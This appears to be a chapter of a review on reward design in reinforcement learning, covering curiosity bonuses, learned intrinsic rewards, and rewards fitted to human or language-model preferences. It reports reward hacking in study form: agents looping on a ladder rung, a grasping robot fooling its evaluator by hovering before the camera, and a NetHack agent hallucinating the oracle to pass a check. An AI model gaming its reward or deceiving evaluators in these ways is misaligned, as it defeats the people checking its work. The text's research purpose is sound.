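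$$i - \gamma^D \times \frac{i}{\gamma^D} = 0$$

In the random display example, with γ at 0.99 and $D$ at 10, the agent gains 0.9 per step for the first ten steps. From then on it gains 0.9 and loses 0.995 at every step, a net loss of 0.095. After discounting, the early gains are worth 8.6 and the endless later losses are worth −8.6. Watching the display is therefore worth nothing overall, and the same is true of every other way of collecting bonuses.

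If the agent's value estimates were perfect from the start, GRM would have no effect. It can help only because the agent responds to the bonus before learning to expect the deduction. As with potential-based shaping, the guarantee covers the best policy, not what the agent will have learned when training stops.

Eric Chen and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as constrained optimisation. Their method, EIPO, lets the agent pursue the bonus only if doing so doesn't reduce the reward it earns from the task. According to *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025), EIPO automatically raises the bonus's weight, β, when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when it doesn't. This is attractive because researchers would otherwise have to guess one value of β for the whole of training.

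*Goal Hijacking* describes another constraint that keeps the agent's policy within a set distance of a policy trained without a bonus. This seems risky in the games that need curiosity. In Venture, the agent without a bonus scored 0, and an agent that had to stay close to that policy might never find a reward either.

### Does the bonus spoil the final policy?

Most studies of curiosity report scores and don't examine how the agents behave. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared the behaviour directly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a 7 by 7 area. It receives a reward for completing the task, and a larger one if it finishes quickly.

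They trained seven variants of a PPO agent, with ten runs of each on every map. One variant had no bonus. Three each had a different bonus, for rarely visited states, unpredictable actions (the entropy of the agent's own policy), or prediction error (the ICM method). The last three combined these same bonuses with GRM.

Bonuses helped most where the task was hard to complete by chance. In a small world with a key and a locked door, the agent without a bonus failed to learn in two of ten runs, while the agents with the count bonus sooner reached nearly the maximum reward. In a larger version, only the agents with count bonuses learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. On a map where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, the agent without a bonus again failed in two runs, and the agents with the plain count and ICM bonuses succeeded in every run.

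FourRooms was the exception, because its start and goal are in random places and the agent has to search. Six of the seven variants could have gained from curiosity, but five of them earned less on average than the agent with no bonus and covered no more of the map. The entropy agents stayed mainly in the starting room. The ICM agents spent much of their time exploring that room and its neighbours, and rarely reached the room with the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the bonus probably distracted them from the task.

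To measure how much a bonus changed the final behaviour, they let each trained agent run for $N$ = 5,000 steps and counted its visits to each square. Policy divergence compares the counts $S$ with those of the agent without a bonus, $S'$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\big|S_{(i,j)} - S'_{(i,j)}\big|$$

The result is 0 if both agents spend the same time on every square, and 2 if they share no squares. Moving a tenth of an agent's time to different squares gives 0.2. In the table, the first number is for the plain bonus and the second is for the same bonus with GRM.

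| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | FourRooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

GRM made the agent behave more like the one without a bonus in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because none of these agents had necessarily reached the best policy.

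A high divergence can mean that the bonus improved the agent's behaviour, because the agent without a bonus was often not very good. In the empty room, each turn takes a step, so the fastest route is along the top wall and then down the side. The agent without a bonus sometimes went along the bottom instead. The entropy agent almost always took the top route, so its divergence of 0.77 mostly reflects an improvement. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judge that the bonuses led to better final policies more often than worse ones.

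That judgement rests largely on looking at maps of where the agents went, in one hand-picked layout per task. The researchers also chose the best β by hand for each bonus and map. A bonus would be tuned less carefully in a large game where each training run takes a lot of compute.

The divergence figures are also hard to interpret. On the map with two doors, the chosen β for the entropy and ICM bonuses was one millionth, yet the agents trained with them had divergences of 0.99 and 0.77. Perhaps even a tiny bonus can steer an agent that hasn't yet found any other reward. But two agents trained without a bonus may also differ this much, depending on what each happened to find first. The published figures don't include that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the divergence is due to curiosity.

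## Reward functions that are themselves learned from the score

The researchers who tested curiosity bonuses chose the form of each bonus and its weight β by hand. A program can instead try many intrinsic rewards and keep the one whose agent ends up with the best score.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise problem. An agent $A$ spends a whole lifetime in an environment $E$, learning from a reward function $r$. The result is a history $h$ of everything it saw and did. A separate fitness function $F$ scores that history by the designer's measure. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average fitness over a set of environments:

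$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(r),\,E}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

The agent learns only from $r$, while the search uses $F$ to compare reward functions. The designer's own measure is among the candidates, so the best reward does at least as well on average in these environments, and often much better.

### Paying for water when only food counts

In the hungry-thirsty world of Singh and colleagues, the agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid of four rooms connected by gaps in the walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary from one lifetime to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

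The obvious reward is a positive number for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues compared it with other ways of giving a value between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst, 3,240 reward functions in all. They let Q-learning agents live for 75,000 steps with each one. The obvious kind of reward did very poorly. The best reward function was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
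|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most for drinking. In that row, not being thirsty adds 0.04 to the reward per step, and the effect of a drink lasts about ten steps, so each drink adds roughly 0.4. If only food were rewarded, the agent's estimate of the value of drinking would rise only after the value of a meal had propagated back through the steps leading to it. The extra 0.04 makes drinking worthwhile from the first time the agent does it.

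Singh and colleagues also tried reward functions that ignored thirst but could give a negative reward for hunger. These did better than the obvious reward, probably because the agent's estimates started near 0, which made untried actions look better than the ones it had tried. Every reward function that beat the best of these included an extra reward for not being thirsty, which worked best at 0.04.

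A much larger reward for not being thirsty does harm. If being hungry but not thirsty earned 1.0, as high as any reward in the table, the agent could stay beside the water, drink whenever it got thirsty and collect nearly the maximum at every step without eating. Singh and colleagues found milder cases, in which the reward function kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best one did but left it too little time to eat.

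### Why the agent's reward should differ from the designer's

The extra reward for water compensates for slow learning. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes a case where using the designer's own measure as the reward traps the agent.

The agent is a bird on a 3 by 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of this world and plans with it, but treats its current observation as the complete state. It therefore has no record of which corridors it has just searched, and its model keeps predicting food where it found food before.

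With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise, the agent usually got stuck, and it ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. Moving at random brought 60.5. The best reward function in the search brought 408.7:

$$r = 0.147 \times [\text{just ate}] + 0.989 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state. Like the bonus in Dyna-Q+, the second term grows the longer the agent goes without taking an action, so the agent keeps moving on to the next corridor.

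Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same test for 200,000 steps and added an agent that remembered which corridors it had searched since it last ate. That agent ate a worm every 9 steps on average. The agent without this memory ate one every 13 steps with the best internal reward, but fewer than two in the whole run with the designer's reward. The internal reward therefore made up for most of the missing memory.

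Potential-based shaping couldn't have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Under this agent's faulty model, the best policy gets stuck, so the agent needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour.

How much the reward should differ from the designer's measure depends on the agent's limits. In another version of the worm world, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan, and searched for the best internal reward at each planning depth. An agent that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward was. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead could always see a route to the worm, and the designer's reward was already the best one for it. At depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

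### Adjusting the reward while the agent learns

Searching in this way takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward must be tested over its own set of complete lifetimes. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward gradually during a single lifetime. Their method worked for agents that plan with a model.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that adjust a policy directly, as PPO does. Their system has a policy with weights θ and a second network, with weights η (eta), that produces the intrinsic reward. Training repeats four steps:

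1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program records the states, actions and extrinsic rewards.
2. The second network gives each recorded step an intrinsic reward. The policy then learns from the sum of the extrinsic reward and β times the intrinsic one. If $J^{\text{ex+in}}$ is the expected return from this sum, the new weights are $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}$.
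3. The program works out how a small change in η would have altered the new policy, and how that would have altered the expected extrinsic return, $J^{\text{ex}}$. The chain rule combines the two: $\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'$.
4. It moves η a small step in the direction that would have raised the extrinsic return.

Training therefore adjusts the policy using both rewards but adjusts the intrinsic reward using only the score. Strictly, the third step requires playing a new game with the new policy. To save time, Zheng and colleagues reused the recorded game and reweighted each action by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take it.

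The locked door shows what this does to a strategy that has stopped working. Suppose each episode consists of one choice, where pushing now earns 0 and the other route earns 5. A single number θ sets the probability of pushing, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and η is the intrinsic reward for pushing, which starts at 0 and has a weight of 1. The average effect of η on the score after one policy update is

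$$\frac{dJ^{\text{ex}}}{d\eta} = \big[-5\,p'(1-p')\big] \times \big[\alpha\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $p'$ is the probability of pushing after the update. The second bracket is the effect of η on θ′, and the first is the effect of θ′ on the score. If α is 0.1 and the agent pushes 90% of the time, the result is about −0.0042. It is negative, so the program lowers the intrinsic reward for pushing, which gives the agent a further reason to stop.

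If the agent pushes 99% of the time, the result is about −0.00005, roughly 85 times smaller. The learned reward changes in the right direction, but most slowly when the agent chooses the failing strategy most often.

### Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Adding the learned reward to A2C, a policy-gradient method, raised the score in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. However, the comparison favours the method, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for each game and reported the best, while the plain A2C agent kept its default settings.

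They also compared the learned reward with a much simpler intrinsic reward, a constant bonus for every step the agent stays alive. The learned reward did better in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

The results from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, are more convincing because the researchers didn't tune the settings for each task. Five simulated bodies learned to move using the PPO algorithm. The program held back the task's reward and delivered it only every 20 steps, while the learned reward was available at every step. This learned reward clearly improved performance for four bodies and worsened it for the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant.

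In a further test, the policy received only the learned reward, not the task's own. It did about as well as with both rewards in three of the five tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive couldn't have achieved this, because it doesn't reward the agent for moving forward. The second network must have learned much of what the task required.

### Tasks that change during a lifetime

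Singh and colleagues had already found a reward function that prepares an agent for a change in its environment. In one of their grid worlds, two boxes contained food only during the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one of the boxes was half open and −0.05 otherwise. These agents learned to find and open the boxes while they were still empty, so they could eat as soon as the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

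Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce rewards of this kind. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with a random policy and learns over many episodes. Only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next. It has a memory and receives the agent's whole history, including past episodes and their extrinsic rewards. Training adjusts the network to raise the extrinsic return over the whole lifetime, while the agent learns only from the network's rewards.

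In one task the agent has to find an invisible goal in four rooms, and the goal stays in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. The count and ICM bonuses kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.

The changing task takes place in a small room with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. Object B always gives −0.5. Of A and C, one gives 1 and the other −1, and these rewards swap every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. After a swap, an agent that has learned to go straight to A loses a point each time it does.

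Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap, while agents that learned from the extrinsic reward, with or without a count bonus, took longer. Zheng and colleagues looked at the rewards around episode 500 to find out why. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward for going to the currently best object turned negative, although that object still gave an extrinsic reward of 1. The policy became less certain, so the agent was already trying alternatives when the swap came.

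The agent can gain more from this preparation than it loses. Suppose it chooses only between A and C and picks the better one 99% of the time, for an average reward of 0.98 per episode. If the negative rewards lower that rate to 90%, the average falls to 0.8, so the agent loses 0.9 points over five such episodes. But the policy's first response to the swap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is now about nine times larger. A wrong choice scores 2 points less than the right one, so the preparation is worthwhile if it prevents a single wrong choice.

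Here the learned reward made the agent less committed to a strategy before that strategy had failed, which is good evidence that learned rewards don't always entrench behaviour.

The swaps came every 250 episodes in every lifetime, so the reward network could learn the schedule, and the negative rewards before the swap show that it did. The result is therefore not evidence that the network can detect an unexpected failure. Zheng and colleagues didn't test swaps at random times, but the network might handle those too, because it responded to evidence in a related task. In that task, the objects' values differed between lifetimes, and the learned reward led the agent to visit A and C once each and then return to whichever had turned out better.

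### Where the learned reward and the score come apart

A reward function learned from the score can still lead the agent to act in ways that don't raise the score. Researchers have suggested several reasons, some better supported than others.

The problem with the clearest experimental support is short look-ahead. In their 2018 method, Zheng and colleagues judged the intrinsic reward by its effect on the score after one policy update. Their later version traces the effect through five updates and uses another network to estimate the extrinsic return over the rest of the agent's lifetime. When they replaced this lifetime measure with the return from one episode, the learned reward did worse in three of their four tasks, including the one with the swaps.

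The related task with varying values shows why. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, with an average of 0, and C is worth anything from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.25. In a single episode, trying A looks like a mistake because C is worth more on average. But over a lifetime of 50 episodes, always choosing C earns 12.5 points on average, while trying both and then staying with the better one earns about 19.3. A reward trained on single episodes will tend to keep the agent at C, so the agent will never find out when A is better.

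A reward learned on a fixed range of tasks can also fail when the environment changes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over combinations of four generic drives. The resulting reward helped PPO on the training tasks and on one new task, where it also beat a novelty bonus. But when the researchers added a reset action that had been absent from the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than PPO with no intrinsic reward. Perhaps resetting let the agent collect the same rewards repeatedly, as the StarCraft agents did with regrowing shields.

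The reward for the invisible goal probably has a similar weakness. It stops rewarding exploration once the agent finds the goal, because every training lifetime had one goal that never moved. If the goal moved halfway through a lifetime, the agent might keep returning to the old place. Those experiments did not test this.

The third suspected cause is training one learner with a reward fitted to another. Planning experiments by Sorg and colleagues make this plausible, because the best reward depended on how far ahead the agent could plan. But the researchers didn't measure how much worse an agent performed when given another agent's reward.

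In 2020, Zheng and colleagues found that a learned reward transferred well to different kinds of agent. They had trained it with a policy-gradient agent, but it also helped agents that used Q-learning, agents whose direction buttons were reversed and agents that could also move diagonally. The reward still applied because it depended on where the agent went, not on which button it pressed. A policy transferred directly to an agent with reversed buttons did badly. The tests used small grid worlds with the same objects as in training, so bigger differences between learners could still matter.

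The method used to train a reward may also work with only one type of learner. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that updates like the 2018 algorithm's work only with policy-gradient agents, and derives a version for any reinforcement-learning agent.

None of these methods corrects a bad score. In CoastRunners, a learned reward should only help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

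Learned reward functions also often lack a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one well-known two-level method, which learns how heavily to weight a shaping reward, has no theorem showing that it preserves the best policy. Such a theorem would not help an agent like the bird, because its reward has to change the policy.

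In some recent work, the learned reward is program code, so a person can read it and look for loops that it rewards. This is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to write and revise such reward functions, and an evolutionary search to keep the best ones. Its agents learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from a score. The paper reports that the rewards generalise robustly.

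*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses separate policies for intrinsic rewards and the task's reward. The designer supplies one or more intrinsic rewards, and each trains its own exploratory policy. The program then estimates how well these policies do on the task's reward and uses the resulting gradients to update a base policy, which is optimized only for the task. An exploratory policy might stay in front of a noisy display without causing the base policy to do the same. But if no exploratory policy ever finds any of the task's reward, the base policy has no signal to learn from.

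## Reward functions learned from human or machine judgement

Nearly all of these methods need a score to test whether a reward function works, and many tasks don't have one. People can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula for a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network to predict which behaviour people would prefer and used its output as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

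### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The method runs three processes at the same time. The agent plays and learns from the reward network's current output. A program picks pairs of clips from this play, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip or marks the two as equally good. The reward network trains on all the decisions so far.

Training uses a formula that turns rewards into a probability of preferring clip A to clip B:

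$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Here $R_A$ is the sum of the network's rewards over every step in clip A, and $R_B$ is the same sum for clip B. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose a character has to climb a ladder to reach a treasure. In clip A, which lasts 25 steps, it spends the last five on the top rung. In clip B, it wanders on the floor. The character doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, but people prefer A 88% of the time because the character nearly reaches it in A. The formula fits this preference if $R_A$ is 2 higher than $R_B$. If the network attributes the whole difference to the top rung, each step there gets a reward of 0.4, and an agent that stands there for 25 steps collects a total reward of 10.

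The people preferred clip A because of what they expected to happen next. The formula has no term for that expectation, so the reward has to be fitted as if they chose the clip for something shown in it.

Human judgements can help an agent learn by rewarding partial progress. In the Atari racing game Enduro, an agent rarely passes other cars by chance. People judging clips of play tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than one that learned from the game's own score.

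A fitted reward can come to favour promising states even without a human judge to anticipate outcomes. Christiano and colleagues also used an automatic judge, which picked the clip with the higher true reward. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 of its comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to reward any behaviour that usually precedes high reward.

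### When getting close pays better than arriving

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines how much harm a reward function can do if it conflates terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which are only a means to something else. Such a function conflates reward and value because it rewards a state for the reward that people expect to follow. The agent that collected useless keys had a similar confusion, but its reward function was correct, whereas here the mistake is in the reward function itself.

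Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designer wants to maximise the average undiscounted reward per step. Let $M$ be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always goes for the goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 19 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

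Suppose a proxy reward gives 1 instead of −1 at the intermediate state. Under the proxy, going for the goal earns 21 points per round trip, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment.

A much smaller mistake would be enough, because staying scores better under the proxy once the intermediate state's reward exceeds about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the goal.

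To define conflation precisely, Marklund and colleagues use the value $V_*(s)$. This is the total amount by which an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the best policy will exceed that policy's long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree β if

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

for some positive number $c$ and some number $k$. These two only change the scale and the zero point of the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The degree β is above 0 and at most 1, and has nothing to do with the weight of a curiosity bonus, for which the same letter is common.

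The table gives the figures for the example, with the value of the common state set to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so it is worth almost as much. A proxy that puts only a tenth of its weight on value therefore gives a reward of nearly 1, the reward that trapped the agent above. In this example, staying is better for any β above about 0.06. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/$M$, so it falls as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to revisit.

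Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this result within the three-state example. It assumes that the degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive level, however small. If $M$ is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1. The proof requires ε to be below a third of that level and $M$ to be above 9 divided by the square of the level. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For a level of 0.1, they require $M$ to be over 900, although 20 was enough in the example.

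### How comparisons produce the mistake

Theorem 2 explains how a fitted reward could conflate reward and value. It assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, while the fitting formula assumes that only the rewards count. It also assumes that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states, and that there is unlimited data.

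Both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out. If one clip ends in $s_1$ and the other in $s_1'$, the person's choice depends on $V(s_1) - V(s_1')$, but the fitting formula models it as depending on $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$. The best-fitting reward therefore equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

Theorem 3 puts this fitted reward into the three-state example, assuming that people's idea of each state's value is correct. The agent again ends up with an average of −1, for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

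$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

If ε is 0.01, $M$ only has to exceed about 1.01. The trip to the goal carries a penalty of 1, so nearly every goal worth pursuing meets this condition. With $M$ at 20, the fitted reward gives 18.6 per step for staying at the intermediate state and about 0.38 for going to the goal.

The people in this theorem know what they want and how close each state is to it, and they make no systematic mistakes. The harm comes entirely from a wrong assumption about how they choose. With longer clips, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but Theorem 1 shows that even a small share of value can cause this harm.

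Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

Changing either one removes the trap in the example. If the agent could leave the common state with probability 0.5 per step, a round trip would take four steps on average and earn 5.25 per step by the proxy, compared with 1 for staying. If the agent couldn't stay at the intermediate state, the extra reward there would only encourage it to set off. Many environments are probably like this, which would help explain why the hints in Enduro helped and did no obvious harm.

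The theorems about the agent's behaviour apply only to the three-state example. In the conference version (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the researchers also caution that the definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a fitted reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipation to influence fitted rewards heavily, but leave a more general definition and theorem to later work.

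One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A reward function fitted to the choices of professional therapists may reward the one-minute exercise because it is a step towards a cure. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the reward stops. The policy with the highest total fitted reward could therefore be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

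### The ladder and the window

The best-known examples of agents looping under a learned reward come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent first learned to imitate an expert player's recorded games, then learned from a reward function fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program compared the clips by the points scored in each.

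The agents performed fairly well while the comparisons continued. In Montezuma's Revenge, they averaged about 3,000 points, compared with 4,640 for a similar agent with access to the true score. In Private Eye, they averaged 52,000, compared with 42,500.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward network from a successful run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Performance did not improve significantly in any game and was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though having a good reward from the start should have made training easier. During training, the reward predicted by the network rose while the actual score collapsed.

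In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe how it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, which the original paper shows in videos. They consider this an example of conflation, because the agent can be on the top rung any number of times but, by their account, can complete the level only once.

In Private Eye, the agent kept accumulating fitted reward as it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the network had learned to reward nearly catching the suspect, and they distinguish this from conflation.

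The ladder fits the theory well, but human anticipation probably didn't cause it. Ibarz and colleagues froze the network from the best of several runs, but they had only one run per game with human judges, so the comparisons probably came from the automatic judge. That judge counted points and ignored how promising a position was.

They attribute this to the fitted reward being imprecise about timing. If a character reaches the top rung and earns points a second later, both events are in the same clip, and comparing whole clips doesn't reveal which one mattered. A network that rewards reaching the top rung can fit such comparisons about as well as one that rewards earning the points. The coin and the right-hand wall in CoinRun create a similar ambiguity, but here it affects the reward function first and then the agent. The learned function may end up rewarding the agent for being about to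 succeed, even though nobody judged the clips that way.

Ibarz and colleagues expected human judges to do well in games that need exploration, because they could favour promising directions. The judges did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but their preferences created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

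People also valued things that earn no points in the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

Comparisons also give little information about how much two rewards differ. A reward of 11 beats a reward of 10 just as a reward of 100 does, so the network can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only from other pairs that happen to fall between them. This contributed to a failure in Seaquest, where the player shoots enemies underwater and has to surface for air. Even with an automatic judge, the agents never learned to surface. Staying down gave them more time to shoot, which outweighed the small penalty for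 ending the game, and the comparisons didn't capture how much more the game gives for bringing divers to the surface.

### What further feedback can correct

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the learned reward function only when the researchers had frozen it. If comparisons continue, the judge soon sees clips of the new behaviour.

The ladder example shows why this can work quickly. Once the agent has learned to stand on the top rung, the network assigns a total reward of 10 to a clip of it standing there and 0 to a clip of it on the floor. The network therefore predicts a 99.995% preference for the ladder clip. Neither clip earns any points, so an automatic judge rates them equal. Because the prediction is badly wrong, training sharply reduces the reward for the top rung.

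A person who judges by closeness to the treasure may still prefer the ladder clip 88% of the time. The fitted total then falls from 10 to 2 (0.08 per step), but the top rung still earns more than the floor, and the agent can collect that reward forever. More comparisons from the same person won't remove the difference. A 1.7-second clip also looks the same whether the agent has just reached the top rung or has been standing there for an hour, so the judge may be unable to notice the loop.

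Earlier, Christiano and colleagues had tested agents whose judges gave all their feedback at the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A judge who has seen only an untrained agent has had no chance to compare an endless rally with a winning shot.

Continued feedback also relies on the judge being able to see what happened. DeepMind describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object.

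### A language model as the judge

A language model can compare events faster than people can, and without tiring. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to judge events in NetHack, the dungeon game in which some agents stayed on the early levels. NetHack displays a short text message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected messages from games played by another agent and asked the model which message in each pair was the better sign. They then fitted a reward to its answers with the usual formula.

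The agent learned with PPO from the fitted reward, either alone or added to the task's reward. The language model never controlled the agent or received its gameplay as input.

An agent trained only on a reward fitted to the language model's preferences got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The agent trained only on the score hurried down the dungeon, where each new level brought points but also stronger monsters. The agent trained only on the fitted reward survived longer, killed more monsters and was less likely to kill its own pet.

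In two tasks that rewarded agents only for reaching the third or fourth level, agents with Motif's fitted reward made good progress. Agents with the task's reward alone, or with RND's curiosity bonus added, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster but RND eventually did better.

The fitted reward is close to a value function, because it rewards events that usually lead to something good. For example, opening a door has no value in itself but often leads to a new room. Klissarov and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the agent gets its reward soon after the useful action. But much the same mixture of means and ends traps the agent in the three-state example.

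Motif has a safeguard against simple loops. If $r(m)$ is the fitted reward for message $m$, and the message has appeared $N(m)$ times in the current episode, the agent receives

$$\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^p}$$

where $p$ is a fixed exponent, and messages with a fitted reward below a threshold give nothing. If $p$ were 2, repeating a message forever would bring in total only about 1.64 times as much as seeing it once.

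Such a safeguard is useful here. In one experiment, the researchers told the language model to prefer agents that go deeper into the dungeon. One of the messages with the highest fitted reward was "The door resists!", which appears when an agent fails to open a door. Without the division, an agent could have earned this reward repeatedly at a stuck door, as the agent at the rattling door did.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

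In NetHack's oracle task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier agents had made no meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. Motif's agent, trained on the sum of the fitted reward and the task's reward, completed it in about 30% of games but almost never left the first level.

D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, describes how an agent passed the test for reaching the oracle without reaching it. The test only checks whether the oracle's symbol is in a square next to the agent. In NetHack, a character that eats certain things hallucinates, and the game then displays monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures. The agent ran in circles on the first level, surviving for thousands of steps until a yellow mould appeared. It killed the mould, ate the corpse and began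 to hallucinate. Then it stood beside another monster without attacking until the game displayed that monster as the oracle.

A commenter on the essay objected that this was implausible. With about 385 types of monster, the agent would need around 137 turns next to one to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that. One of the paper's two lead authors looked again and found that the agent also exploited the Enter key, which changed the monster's hallucinated appearance without letting any game time pass. The agent could press it until the oracle appeared, and the monster couldn't attack in the meantime.

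Neither reward had led to this behaviour on its own. The agent never found the oracle with either one, though it played sensibly with the fitted reward alone and learned nothing with the task's reward alone. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour produce unwanted behaviour when added together.

Although both rewards were called "acceptable", the task's reward was faulty from the start because it counted a hallucinated oracle as a real one. It was harmless by itself only because the agent lacked the skills to exploit it. Adding the fitted reward taught the agent those skills, such as staying alive and fighting. D'Oro gives much the same explanation. The finding still matters in practice, because engineers who tested each reward separately would have found nothing wrong.

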